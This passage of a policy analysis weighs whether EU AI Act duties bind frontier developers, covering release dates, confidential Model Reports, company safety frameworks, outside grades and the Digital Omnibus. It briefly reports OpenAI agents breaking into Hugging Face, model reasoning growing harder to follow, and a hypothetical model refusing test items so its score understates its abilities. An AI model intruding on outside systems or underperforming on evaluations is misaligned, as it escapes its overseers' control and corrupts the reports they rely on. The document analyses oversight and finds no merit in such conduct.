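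Developers can also use delays as a bargaining tool. On 19 September 2024 Meta and dozens of other companies and researchers published an open letter warning that inconsistent regulation would deprive Europe of multimodal models. Six days later Meta released Llama 3.2 with its European exclusion. Meta may well have had genuine doubts about the law, but the exclusion also gave its campaign a concrete example. A developer that wants weaker rules in 2027 would have the same incentive to blame the AI Act for a delay it would have chosen anyway.

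News reports can blame regulation for a delayed EU release even when the company hasn't. In early 2025, OpenAI brought its Operator agent to Britain, Japan, Brazil and other countries, but not to the EU. MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT's Operator, its new AI agent, is yet to launch in Europe* blamed regulatory hurdles, though OpenAI had said only that it was still working on the European launch. Britain's inclusion does suggest an obstacle specific to the EU, but it doesn't show which law was responsible.

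### Patterns that would be informative in 2027

Further same-day launches would each be only weak evidence that the rules do not bind. Suppose a developer releases a model in the EU and the US on the same day with probability 0.90 if the rules bind and 0.97 if they do not. One such launch would lower a reader's estimate of the probability that they bind from 50% to 48%. Ten such launches by one company would be weaker evidence than ten independent observations.

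A model that reached the US, Britain and Switzerland on the same day but the EU weeks later would be far more informative, because it would largely rule out data protection law as the cause of the delay. If such a release has a probability of 0.06 when the rules bind and 0.01 when they do not, it would raise the estimated probability that they bind from 50% to 86%. The evidence would be stronger still if the developer's smaller models, trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, reached the EU on time. The duties on systemic risk normally start at that threshold, while privacy law applies regardless of training compute.

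The Commission could make such comparisons easier by publishing its list of systemic-risk models with the date each entered the EU market. Without that list, outsiders have to piece the dates together from company announcements.

Differences in safeguards between the EU and other countries would be stronger evidence that EU rules bind developers than differences in release dates. A developer might, for example, block a form of manipulation only for EU accounts, or introduce a safeguard in Europe first and extend it to other countries months later. Either would be hard to attribute to American law. The evidence would be stronger still if the change came soon after a model evaluation or a published finding by the Commission.

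Withdrawals of older models could also show whether the rules bind developers. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, and a developer may prefer to withdraw an old model rather than document it. If several developers stopped selling older models in the EU in July 2027 but kept selling them in the US and Britain, the deadline would be the obvious explanation. A worldwide retirement would be weak evidence because companies often drop old models, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in June 2026.

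## The reports developers file on their models

Signatories of the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report explaining how they tested a model, what they found and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. These reports reveal more than launch dates do about what developers did before a launch, and they could be the best evidence of whether the rules change developers' work. However, the Code lets signatories keep most of the reports' content confidential.

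### What a Model Report contains

The core of the report is a detailed justification for releasing the model, according to the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The signatory must argue that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, state the safety margin, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

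The signatory then has to supply every test result that helps explain the risks, and describe how it ran and scored the tests. It must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. The samples make it harder to hide a bad test. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved only 10% of a set of biology problems. If three of the five samples show the model refusing to try, the low score is weak evidence of what the model can do.

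The report also covers the model's safeguards and their limitations, how its weights are protected, and the developer's plans for the next six months. It must describe wider changes in risk, and one of the Code's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about that problem in November 2026, although their Model Reports should already have mentioned it if it affected their models.

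Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. The signatory must include the evaluators' own reports, if available, or explain why no evaluator took part.

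### When the report is due

The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 working days late, but must send an interim version without delay. For a model launched on Monday 11 January 2027, the full report could arrive on 1 February, when millions of people might already be using the model. The interim version must justify the release, but the test results can follow in the full report. The Office doesn't approve reports, so a poor one does not stop a launch.

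A signatory must update the report if something seriously undermines its justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a better testing method. If the developer changes the model in a way that affects the justification, for example by giving it new tools, the developer must finish updating the report before customers get the change. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like a reason to update OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders can't see whether OpenAI did so.

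Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe.

The AI Office needs staff to read these reports. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. If ten developers each sent four new reports and two updates a year, the Office would receive 60 documents, more than one a week. The same experts wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, but it has about 40.

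### What the public gets to see

A Model Report applies a company's safety framework to a particular model and goes to the AI Office. The framework itself sets out the company's general policy, including the levels of risk it recognises and what it will do at each. A system card is a separate, public document about a particular model that many companies issue at launch, and the Code does not prescribe its contents.

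The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office their full framework within five working days of approving it. The framework must describe the safeguards the company would need at each risk level and estimate when the company will first have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken a safeguard if published. They don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model, which could exempt many smaller versions of a company's best model. The signatory decides first whether publication is necessary, so it could publish nothing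 about a new model and still argue that it had followed the Code.

There are some good reasons to keep these reports confidential. Publishing a full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would help people who want to do the same, and a developer may be more candid with an official than with the public. But outsiders cannot tell a thorough confidential report from a thin one.

### What signatories have published

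OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, about nine weeks before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI (2026) says that the document covers both the EU Code and California's SB 53, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work. The new framework is OpenAI's public summary of the framework it must send to the AI Office.

Anthropic also separates legal compliance from voluntary policy. Anthropic (2026) describes its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, as its means of complying with SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months explaining why it continues to develop and release its models. These reports are closer to a public Model Report than anything the Code requires, so they are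 weak evidence of the Code's influence.

Google has kept a single framework. It published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, and a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI reviewed it in Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed new thresholds that trigger safeguards before a risk becomes severe, but found that Google doesn't say who can block a release and promises to involve outsiders only "as needed". Google also publishes risk reports on individual models. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind concedes that its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are "highly uncertain" because historical data is so scarce.

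Google's new security standard may be the best public sign that the Code changed a company's plans. Version 3.1 adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The Code requires signatories to plan for insiders and for non-state attackers with up to €1 million to spend. Both the Code and Google's standard include background checks. These measures cost more than adding text to a policy. But Google may have had other reasons for adopting them. California's law also requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and according to the review, the industry increasingly takes insider threats seriously.

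How developers treat harmful manipulation is another clue, because the Code requires every signatory to assess it and American state laws largely leave it out. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating manipulation as a risk to test for before release (Fortune, 2025), but in May 2026 it included manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators. Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December 2025 without listing manipulation, but its July 2026 description of the framework included it.

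The Code is the most likely reason for both changes, but adding a risk to a list takes little effort. OpenAI's framework also describes cyberattacks and weapons risks in almost the same words as the Code, which shows that its lawyers read the Code but not whether its engineers changed their tests.

The companies present the Code as a continuation of what they already did. Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that the Code advanced principles it had long championed. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, cited years of testing and system cards. Both companies had an interest in looking responsible from the start, but their frameworks do date from 2023. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, written while the Code was still a draft, collects passages relevant to the draft's safety measures from the public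 documents of over a dozen companies. Many of the Code's requirements therefore had precedents before anyone signed it.

The evidence is weaker for xAI and Mistral. xAI's risk management framework is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the Code appeared, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But xAI had already promised a framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit of governments and companies. Mistral signed the whole Code, yet Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives it zero for disclosing how it acquires training data and quotes the company as saying, "We do not communicate on our training datasets". That policy is hard to reconcile with the Act's duty to publish a training-data summary.

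### How outsiders grade the companies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

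Low scores are unsurprising when a young industry is measured against the standards of much older ones. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers in every area would score 54%. This figure is more relevant to the Code than the low scores are, because the Code requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A company that scores 18% would struggle to argue that it meets this requirement when it could score 54% by using its competitors' existing methods, although the study's criteria differ from the Code's. The study came out before OpenAI's new framework and Google's version 3.1.

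The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies about twice a year. For the winter 2025 grades, a panel of academics and governance experts examined public material on eight companies and survey answers from five of them, according to Fortune (2025). Few grades were above a C. Every company received a D or an F on its plans for controlling superintelligent AI.

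The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies and six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* give these scores:

| Company | Score | Signed the Code's safety chapter |
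|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | Yes |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Yes |

Signatories of the Code hold the top three places and two of the bottom three. Meta, which refused to sign, rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Signing the Code is therefore a poor predictor of a company's score. The three leaders had published frameworks before the Code existed, so the Code can't explain much of their lead.

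The index itself also affects developers' behaviour. The Future of Life Institute writes in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. A developer that publishes a better framework in 2027 may be trying to improve its grade.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers' most worrying finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Signatories to the Code also promise to develop or release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is a loose constraint because each company sets its own criteria, but it matters more once a company has dropped its voluntary promise, because fewer other constraints on a release remain.

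All these grades rest mainly on what companies publish or tell reviewers, so a company with a poor grade may have sent the AI Office an excellent Model Report, or vice versa.

### What officials have said

Officials' public remarks are mostly about cooperation in general. Bertuzzi reported that an official complained in March 2026 that larger developers hesitated to share information. The complaint may have extended to Model Reports, since systemic-risk models usually come from larger developers, but the only document the official reportedly named was the training-data summary.

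The European Commission later gave a more favorable account, writing that most of the relevant developers "are implementing" the Code. It described the AI Office's dialogues as a way to improve how developers assess and reduce risks, so the Office evidently saw room for improvement. The Commission gave no example of a report that improved. The documents from OpenAI and Anthropic that the Office later judged insufficient concerned the year's incidents and may not have included Model Reports.

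The AI Office also meets signatories in a taskforce, which has discussed two difficult parts of the Code, risk forecasts and harmful manipulation. Forecasts are useful because the AI Office can compare them with what happens. If a company predicts that its models will reach the next level of hacking ability in 2029 and one does so in 2027, the AI Office has a reason to question the company's planning. Manipulation is difficult because developers have much less experience of testing for it than for hacking or weapons risks. The AI Office may use the taskforce to press companies to develop such tests, or companies may persuade it to wait.

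### A test of substance

A report can be hundreds of pages long and contain nothing that could have stopped a release. Five questions help to distinguish a substantial report from a long one:

1. Does the developer state a limit that the model could fail to meet?
2. Does it give the model's results against that limit?
3. Did outside evaluators have enough time and access to check those results?
4. Do particular results lead to particular safeguards?
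5. Did the findings change a decision?

A hypothetical report that passes might set a limit, such as 10 percentage points, on how much a model may improve a beginner's score in a test of dangerous laboratory skills. In the company's trial, the model improves scores by 14 points. Outside evaluators confirm the result after 20 working days with a version of the model that has no safeguards. The company then adds a filter, repeats the trial and launches three weeks late.

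Even this report would not prove that EU law caused the delay, because the company's own policy might have required the same steps. But if a report fails all five questions, the rule it describes is very unlikely to bind the developer.

### The test applied to OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a good document to try the test on, because OpenAI published it and wrote it partly for the Code. It is a framework, so the results and decisions about each model belong in other documents.

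OpenAI defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier, for example, if it gives beginners with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model could clearly meet that definition, but OpenAI publishes no test score that would determine whether it does, and describes the decision as "a holistic judgment".

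OpenAI lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires measurable tiers for each of the four risks it names, including this one. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. That may be right for influence operations, which are easier to recognise from the behaviour of many accounts than from a laboratory test. The version OpenAI sent to the AI Office may contain more detail, but OpenAI would have little reason to call its approach exploratory if it had already defined such tiers.

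**Results against the limit.** The framework contains none. OpenAI puts them in its Model Reports and publishes details in system cards.

OpenAI's public promise on outside evaluation is weaker than the one it made by signing the Code. Under the Code, signatories "will ensure" that independent evaluators test a model unless an exception applies. OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, possibly including independent evaluators, and does not promise them a minimum period or a particular kind of access.

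OpenAI promises not to release a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is too high. It lists many safeguards but doesn't say publicly which ones each tier requires.

OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. This is a real precaution, but the company doesn't name the models here or describe what it did differently as a result.

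The framework answers the first question for three of the four risks, answers the fourth and fifth questions only in general terms, and leaves the second and third open. The Code lets a signatory skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities "have not changed", whereas OpenAI will skip it if they "have not materially changed". A developer that changes its models every few weeks could often use the word "materially" to justify skipping an update.

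GPT-6 Astra is at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a level whose definition appears to match the third and highest cyber tier in the new framework. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so if the two levels are the same, OpenAI needs a fourth. Outsiders can check whether it adds one, because the company promises to publish material changes to the new framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. A new tier with a clear limit would be modest evidence that the Code shapes how OpenAI plans for stronger models. If OpenAI never adds one and the AI Office doesn't object, the requirement has little practical effect.

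### What could reveal the quality of the reports

The most informative documents will probably stay confidential through 2027, but some of their contents could still come out. The table gives illustrative probabilities for a reader who starts at 50%. More than one of the events in the table could happen.

| By the end of 2027 | If the rules bind | If they do not | New estimate that they bind |
|---|---|---|---|
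| AI Office criticises a report and the developer changes its testing | 15% | 3% | 83% |
| AI Office publicly finds a report inadequate and nothing changes | 5% | 8% | 38% |
| A whistleblower shows that a report left out bad results | 4% | 12% | 25% |
| A developer publishes a nearly complete report that shows a changed release decision | 12% | 4% | 75% |
| None of these | 68% | 75% | 48% |

The AI Office could publish useful findings without naming anyone, such as how many reports included an outside evaluation, how long the evaluators had, and how many releases a developer delayed or restricted because of its tests. If nearly every report described an outside evaluation in 2027, up from half in 2025, the requirement would probably be having some effect, though the new Illinois audit rule could explain part of the change.

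Formal proceedings would reveal more about a single company. A case about a weak justification would matter more than one about a missing or late report, because the Commission would have to explain what an acceptable justification looks like. A case about a missing or late report would mainly teach developers to meet the deadline.

Whistleblowers could reveal facts that neither the company nor the Commission would publish, such as that staff wrote a report after executives had set the launch date. They are more likely to come forward about bad reports than good ones, so a leak about one developer shows little about the others. The absence of leaks shows even less, since employees risk their careers by speaking out. The Code encourages signatories to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate.

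Voluntary publication has the opposite bias, because developers choose what to release and have more reason to publish a good report. Still, a report that describes a failed test and a delayed launch is more convincing than one in which every result was reassuring. It would be stronger evidence that the EU rules bind developers if the failed test concerned manipulation.

Outsiders can also repeat an existing comparison without seeing confidential documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared the Code's testing requirements with what eight companies had published about particular models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Repeating this for models released in late 2027 would show whether companies disclose more about how hard they try to bring out dangerous abilities. Any increase would be easiest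 to credit to the Code if it were larger among signatories than among Meta and the Chinese developers.

The next version of OpenAI's framework may be the simplest sign to watch. OpenAI has publicly argued that measurable tiers for manipulation are less useful than monitoring, so adding them would be evidence that the rules bind. Assuming OpenAI has a 40% chance of adding them if the rules bind and a 15% chance if they don't, the change would raise the estimated probability that the rules bind from 50% to 73%. Published test results against those tiers would raise it further, because OpenAI would then have done the testing as well as promised it.

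## The Digital Omnibus and what it delayed

The EU can also change the AI Act. In July 2026, days before the Commission gained its powers over model developers, the EU postponed much of the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus did not delay the rules for frontier models, but a developer that expects them to be delayed next has less reason to spend money on complying now.

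### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The law firm Cooley traces it to complaints from companies and member states about the upcoming rules for high-risk AI systems. Companies needed technical standards to show compliance, and the standards weren't ready. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission had put forward ten "Omnibus" packages since February 2025, in fields from agriculture to defence.

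The Commission wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but to be no later than December 2027 for most high-risk systems, as Christoph explains. The final law has fixed dates instead. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April 2026 but disagreed over products that EU safety law already covers, according to the legal news site Mondaq. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June.

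The law entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal and six days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply.

### What moved and what stayed

The table compares the original dates with those in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
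| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Deadline for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

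Many high-risk systems will be exempt for longer than the table suggests. A hiring tool that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the requirements until its design changes significantly. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The marking delay gave frontier developers only four more months to make their chatbots mark text and images in a way that machines can detect, and only for systems launched before August. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system, kept their original date. Uuk reported that Anthropic was already explaining in August how it would mark Claude's text.

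Article 113 sets the Act's start dates. The Omnibus rewrote the parts of that article on banned practices and high-risk systems. It kept the August 2025 start date for the model duties and the general date of 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers over models began. None of the law's 43 amendments to the Act changes Articles 53 and 55, which contain the model duties, or the articles on information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines for models.

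Two smaller amendments do affect model developers. The first lets them process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases. The second removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, which closes one possible route to extending the Code to companies that have not signed it. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

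### New powers, mostly over systems

The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI develops both the product and the model. If a retailer builds an assistant on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model. The Office is also solely responsible for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. According to Uuk, this includes ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large search engine.

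National authorities continue to supervise some AI systems even when one company develops both the model and the system built on it. These exceptions cover AI in products under EU safety law, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

The AI Office gained strong tools for this work, but most of them do not apply to models:

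| Power | Over models | Over systems the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect premises and question staff | No | Yes, at premises in the EU |
| Make commitments binding | Yes, since before the Omnibus | Yes |
| Fine a company | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to 3% or €15 million for most breaches, more for banned practices |
| Impose daily penalties until a company obeys | No | Yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover |
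| Duty to publish decisions on fines and commitments | No | Yes, naming the company |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million, so ignoring an order about its chatbot for 100 days could cost it €274 million on top of any fine. The Commission cannot impose daily penalties on a developer that ignores an order about a model.

The publication duty will also make cases about systems easier for the public to follow. The AI Office will have to publish the main content of any commitment it accepts about a chatbot, but it could accept a commitment about the model inside that chatbot without publishing anything.

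In an inspection, officials can copy records, seal rooms and ask employees for explanations. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Office can recover its costs if it finds a breach. But officials can only enter premises in the EU, and the American developers do much of their research and training elsewhere. An inspection of a Dublin office might turn up emails about a product launch, but it would be less likely to reveal how engineers in San Francisco isolated a test.

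Evidence from an inspection might still help in a case about a model, because the Omnibus limits the use of such evidence to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the model duties are part of the same regulation. A developer could object that the Commission was using a power over systems to get around limits on its powers over models. That objection would be strong if officials had announced an inspection of a chatbot and then asked only about the training of an unreleased model.

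Until December 2027, when most high-risk duties start to apply, the AI Office can use these tools mainly to enforce the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices. The banned practices include harmful manipulation and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The tools would add little to the possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern how the companies tested their models.

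The amended Article 64 requires that the Office receive "adequate resources" to enforce the Act. The preamble mentions enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the law sets no number and leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. Christoph warned that the new responsibilities would worsen the Office's staff shortage. Because the duty covers work on both models and systems, the Office could hire 20 people in 2027 and assign them all to chatbots and search engines, which would not strengthen its supervision of frontier models.

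### The case that frontier rules are next

The EU has shown it can change the Act quickly, shortly before a deadline and with little opposition. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems, so developers have some reason to discount its promises about the remaining rules.

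Pressure for simpler rules also continues. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo objects to excessive demands on high-risk systems, but companies that are still dissatisfied may ask for a second round of amendments, and model developers could join them.

The US government opposes international AI regulation, saying it harms innovation, and President Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax". Days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. His main targets were the laws on online platforms and competition, but the same pressure could work against the AI Act. In September 2026, according to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, Ursula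 von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to increase regulation, given the economic and geopolitical downsides of acting alone.

The official reason for the delay was that standards were missing, but this doesn't apply to frontier models, because their developers already have the Code. The model duties already applied when the Commission made its proposal, so to delay them too, the EU would have had to suspend existing rules.

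### The case that sparing them shows commitment

The Omnibus gave lawmakers an easy opportunity to weaken the frontier rules. They were already amending the Act, a large majority wanted to reduce burdens, and industry had asked for a pause on the duties for models as well as those for high-risk systems. Lawmakers granted the pause only for high-risk systems and gave the AI Office more work and more powers. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL told its members that the law was "quite the opposite" of a general slowdown in enforcement.

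The decision to spare the model rules from delay is more impressive given its timing. Parliament and the Council approved the text before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so lawmakers were not reacting to that scandal. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April may have influenced the final talks, but the Commission's proposal had spared the model rules five months earlier.

Politicians can also support simpler rules while wanting strict treatment of frontier models. The EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026) welcomed the extra time for companies, but Axel Voss, a German member of the group, complained in the autumn that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. A politician whose voters work for a European manufacturer has particular reason to want relief for that company, and can still want stricter supervision of OpenAI.

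That is also the main weakness of the argument. High-risk rules affect companies across the European economy, whereas the heaviest model duties affect a few developers, most of them American, so keeping those duties cost European industry little. It may have cost the developers little too, if they were already doing most of what the Code requires. In that case, keeping the duties took little political courage.

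Civil society groups gave less weight to the rules that lawmakers left unchanged. In November 2025, more than 120 organisations attacked the wider Digital Omnibus package as a historic rollback of digital rights. A year later, the groups that wrote to EU leaders about frontier AI asked for full enforcement of the existing rules, which could go unenforced even if they were never amended.

The two arguments nearly cancel out. Suppose a reader starts at 50% that the EU would weaken the frontier rules under further pressure. If the EU had a 90% chance of delaying the high-risk rules if it would yield and 70% if it would not, the delay raises the estimate to 56%. If the chance that it would then spare the model rules was 60% if it would yield and 90% if it would not, the estimate falls to 46%.

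### Changes to watch for in 2027

**A second round of simplification.** The Commission began a "fitness check" of its digital laws alongside the Omnibus, and the results could lead to more amendments. At the speed of the first Omnibus, a proposal would have to appear by late April 2027 to become law that year. A proposal to suspend Article 55 would be strong evidence that the EU is retreating, even before a vote, because developers could start to plan for it. Another delay for high-risk systems would be weak evidence about the rules for frontier models, and there are some signs against one. In November, the Commission was consulting on a template that some users of high-risk systems will need from 2 December 2027, according to Uuk.

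The Commission can change the 10^25 compute threshold without a new law. Its amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the automatic presumption for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. This could be a sensible update, but it would look like a concession if the Commission then designated none of the models below the new threshold.

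The AI Office can make the Code of Practice stricter by changing how it interprets it. In July it told signatories that they could use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. These clauses let a company consider deploying an unsafe model because a competitor has done so. If a signatory removed or narrowed its clause after this guidance, that would be modest evidence that the Code affects its policy. The Act also lets the Commission go further and impose common rules on model developers if it finds a code inadequate. Those rules would cover the Code's subjects and bind Meta as well.

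Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The Financial Times reported that the EU then renewed its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one more likely. But the president still controls much of trade policy, and the EU could make a concession in trade talks without amending the Act. If the Commission postponed its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic during tariff talks and gave no legal reason, that would be a worse sign for enforcement than a harsh American speech about EU rules.

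Some members of Parliament want to strengthen the Act by adding liability rules for harm caused by AI. The Commission must also evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, so it may start collecting evidence in 2027. A proposal to extend inspections and daily penalties to model developers would be a good sign, particularly if it followed a case where the Commission failed to get information.

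The table gives illustrative probabilities for the most important legal change by the end of 2027, for a reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the rules bind.

| Most important change by the end of 2027 | If the rules bind | If they do not | New estimate that they bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to suspend or cut the model duties | 7% | 12% | 37% |
| Higher compute threshold and no new designations | 8% | 15% | 35% |
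| Stricter Code or a proposal for new powers over models | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| None of these | 65% | 63% | 51% |

Developers' lobbying could be more revealing than the amendments. A company has little reason to fight a rule that doesn't burden it, so if OpenAI or Google campaigned hard against a particular duty, that would suggest the duty is burdensome. The most useful evidence would be a specific complaint, such as that outside evaluations delay each release by a month, because outsiders could compare it with the company's release dates.
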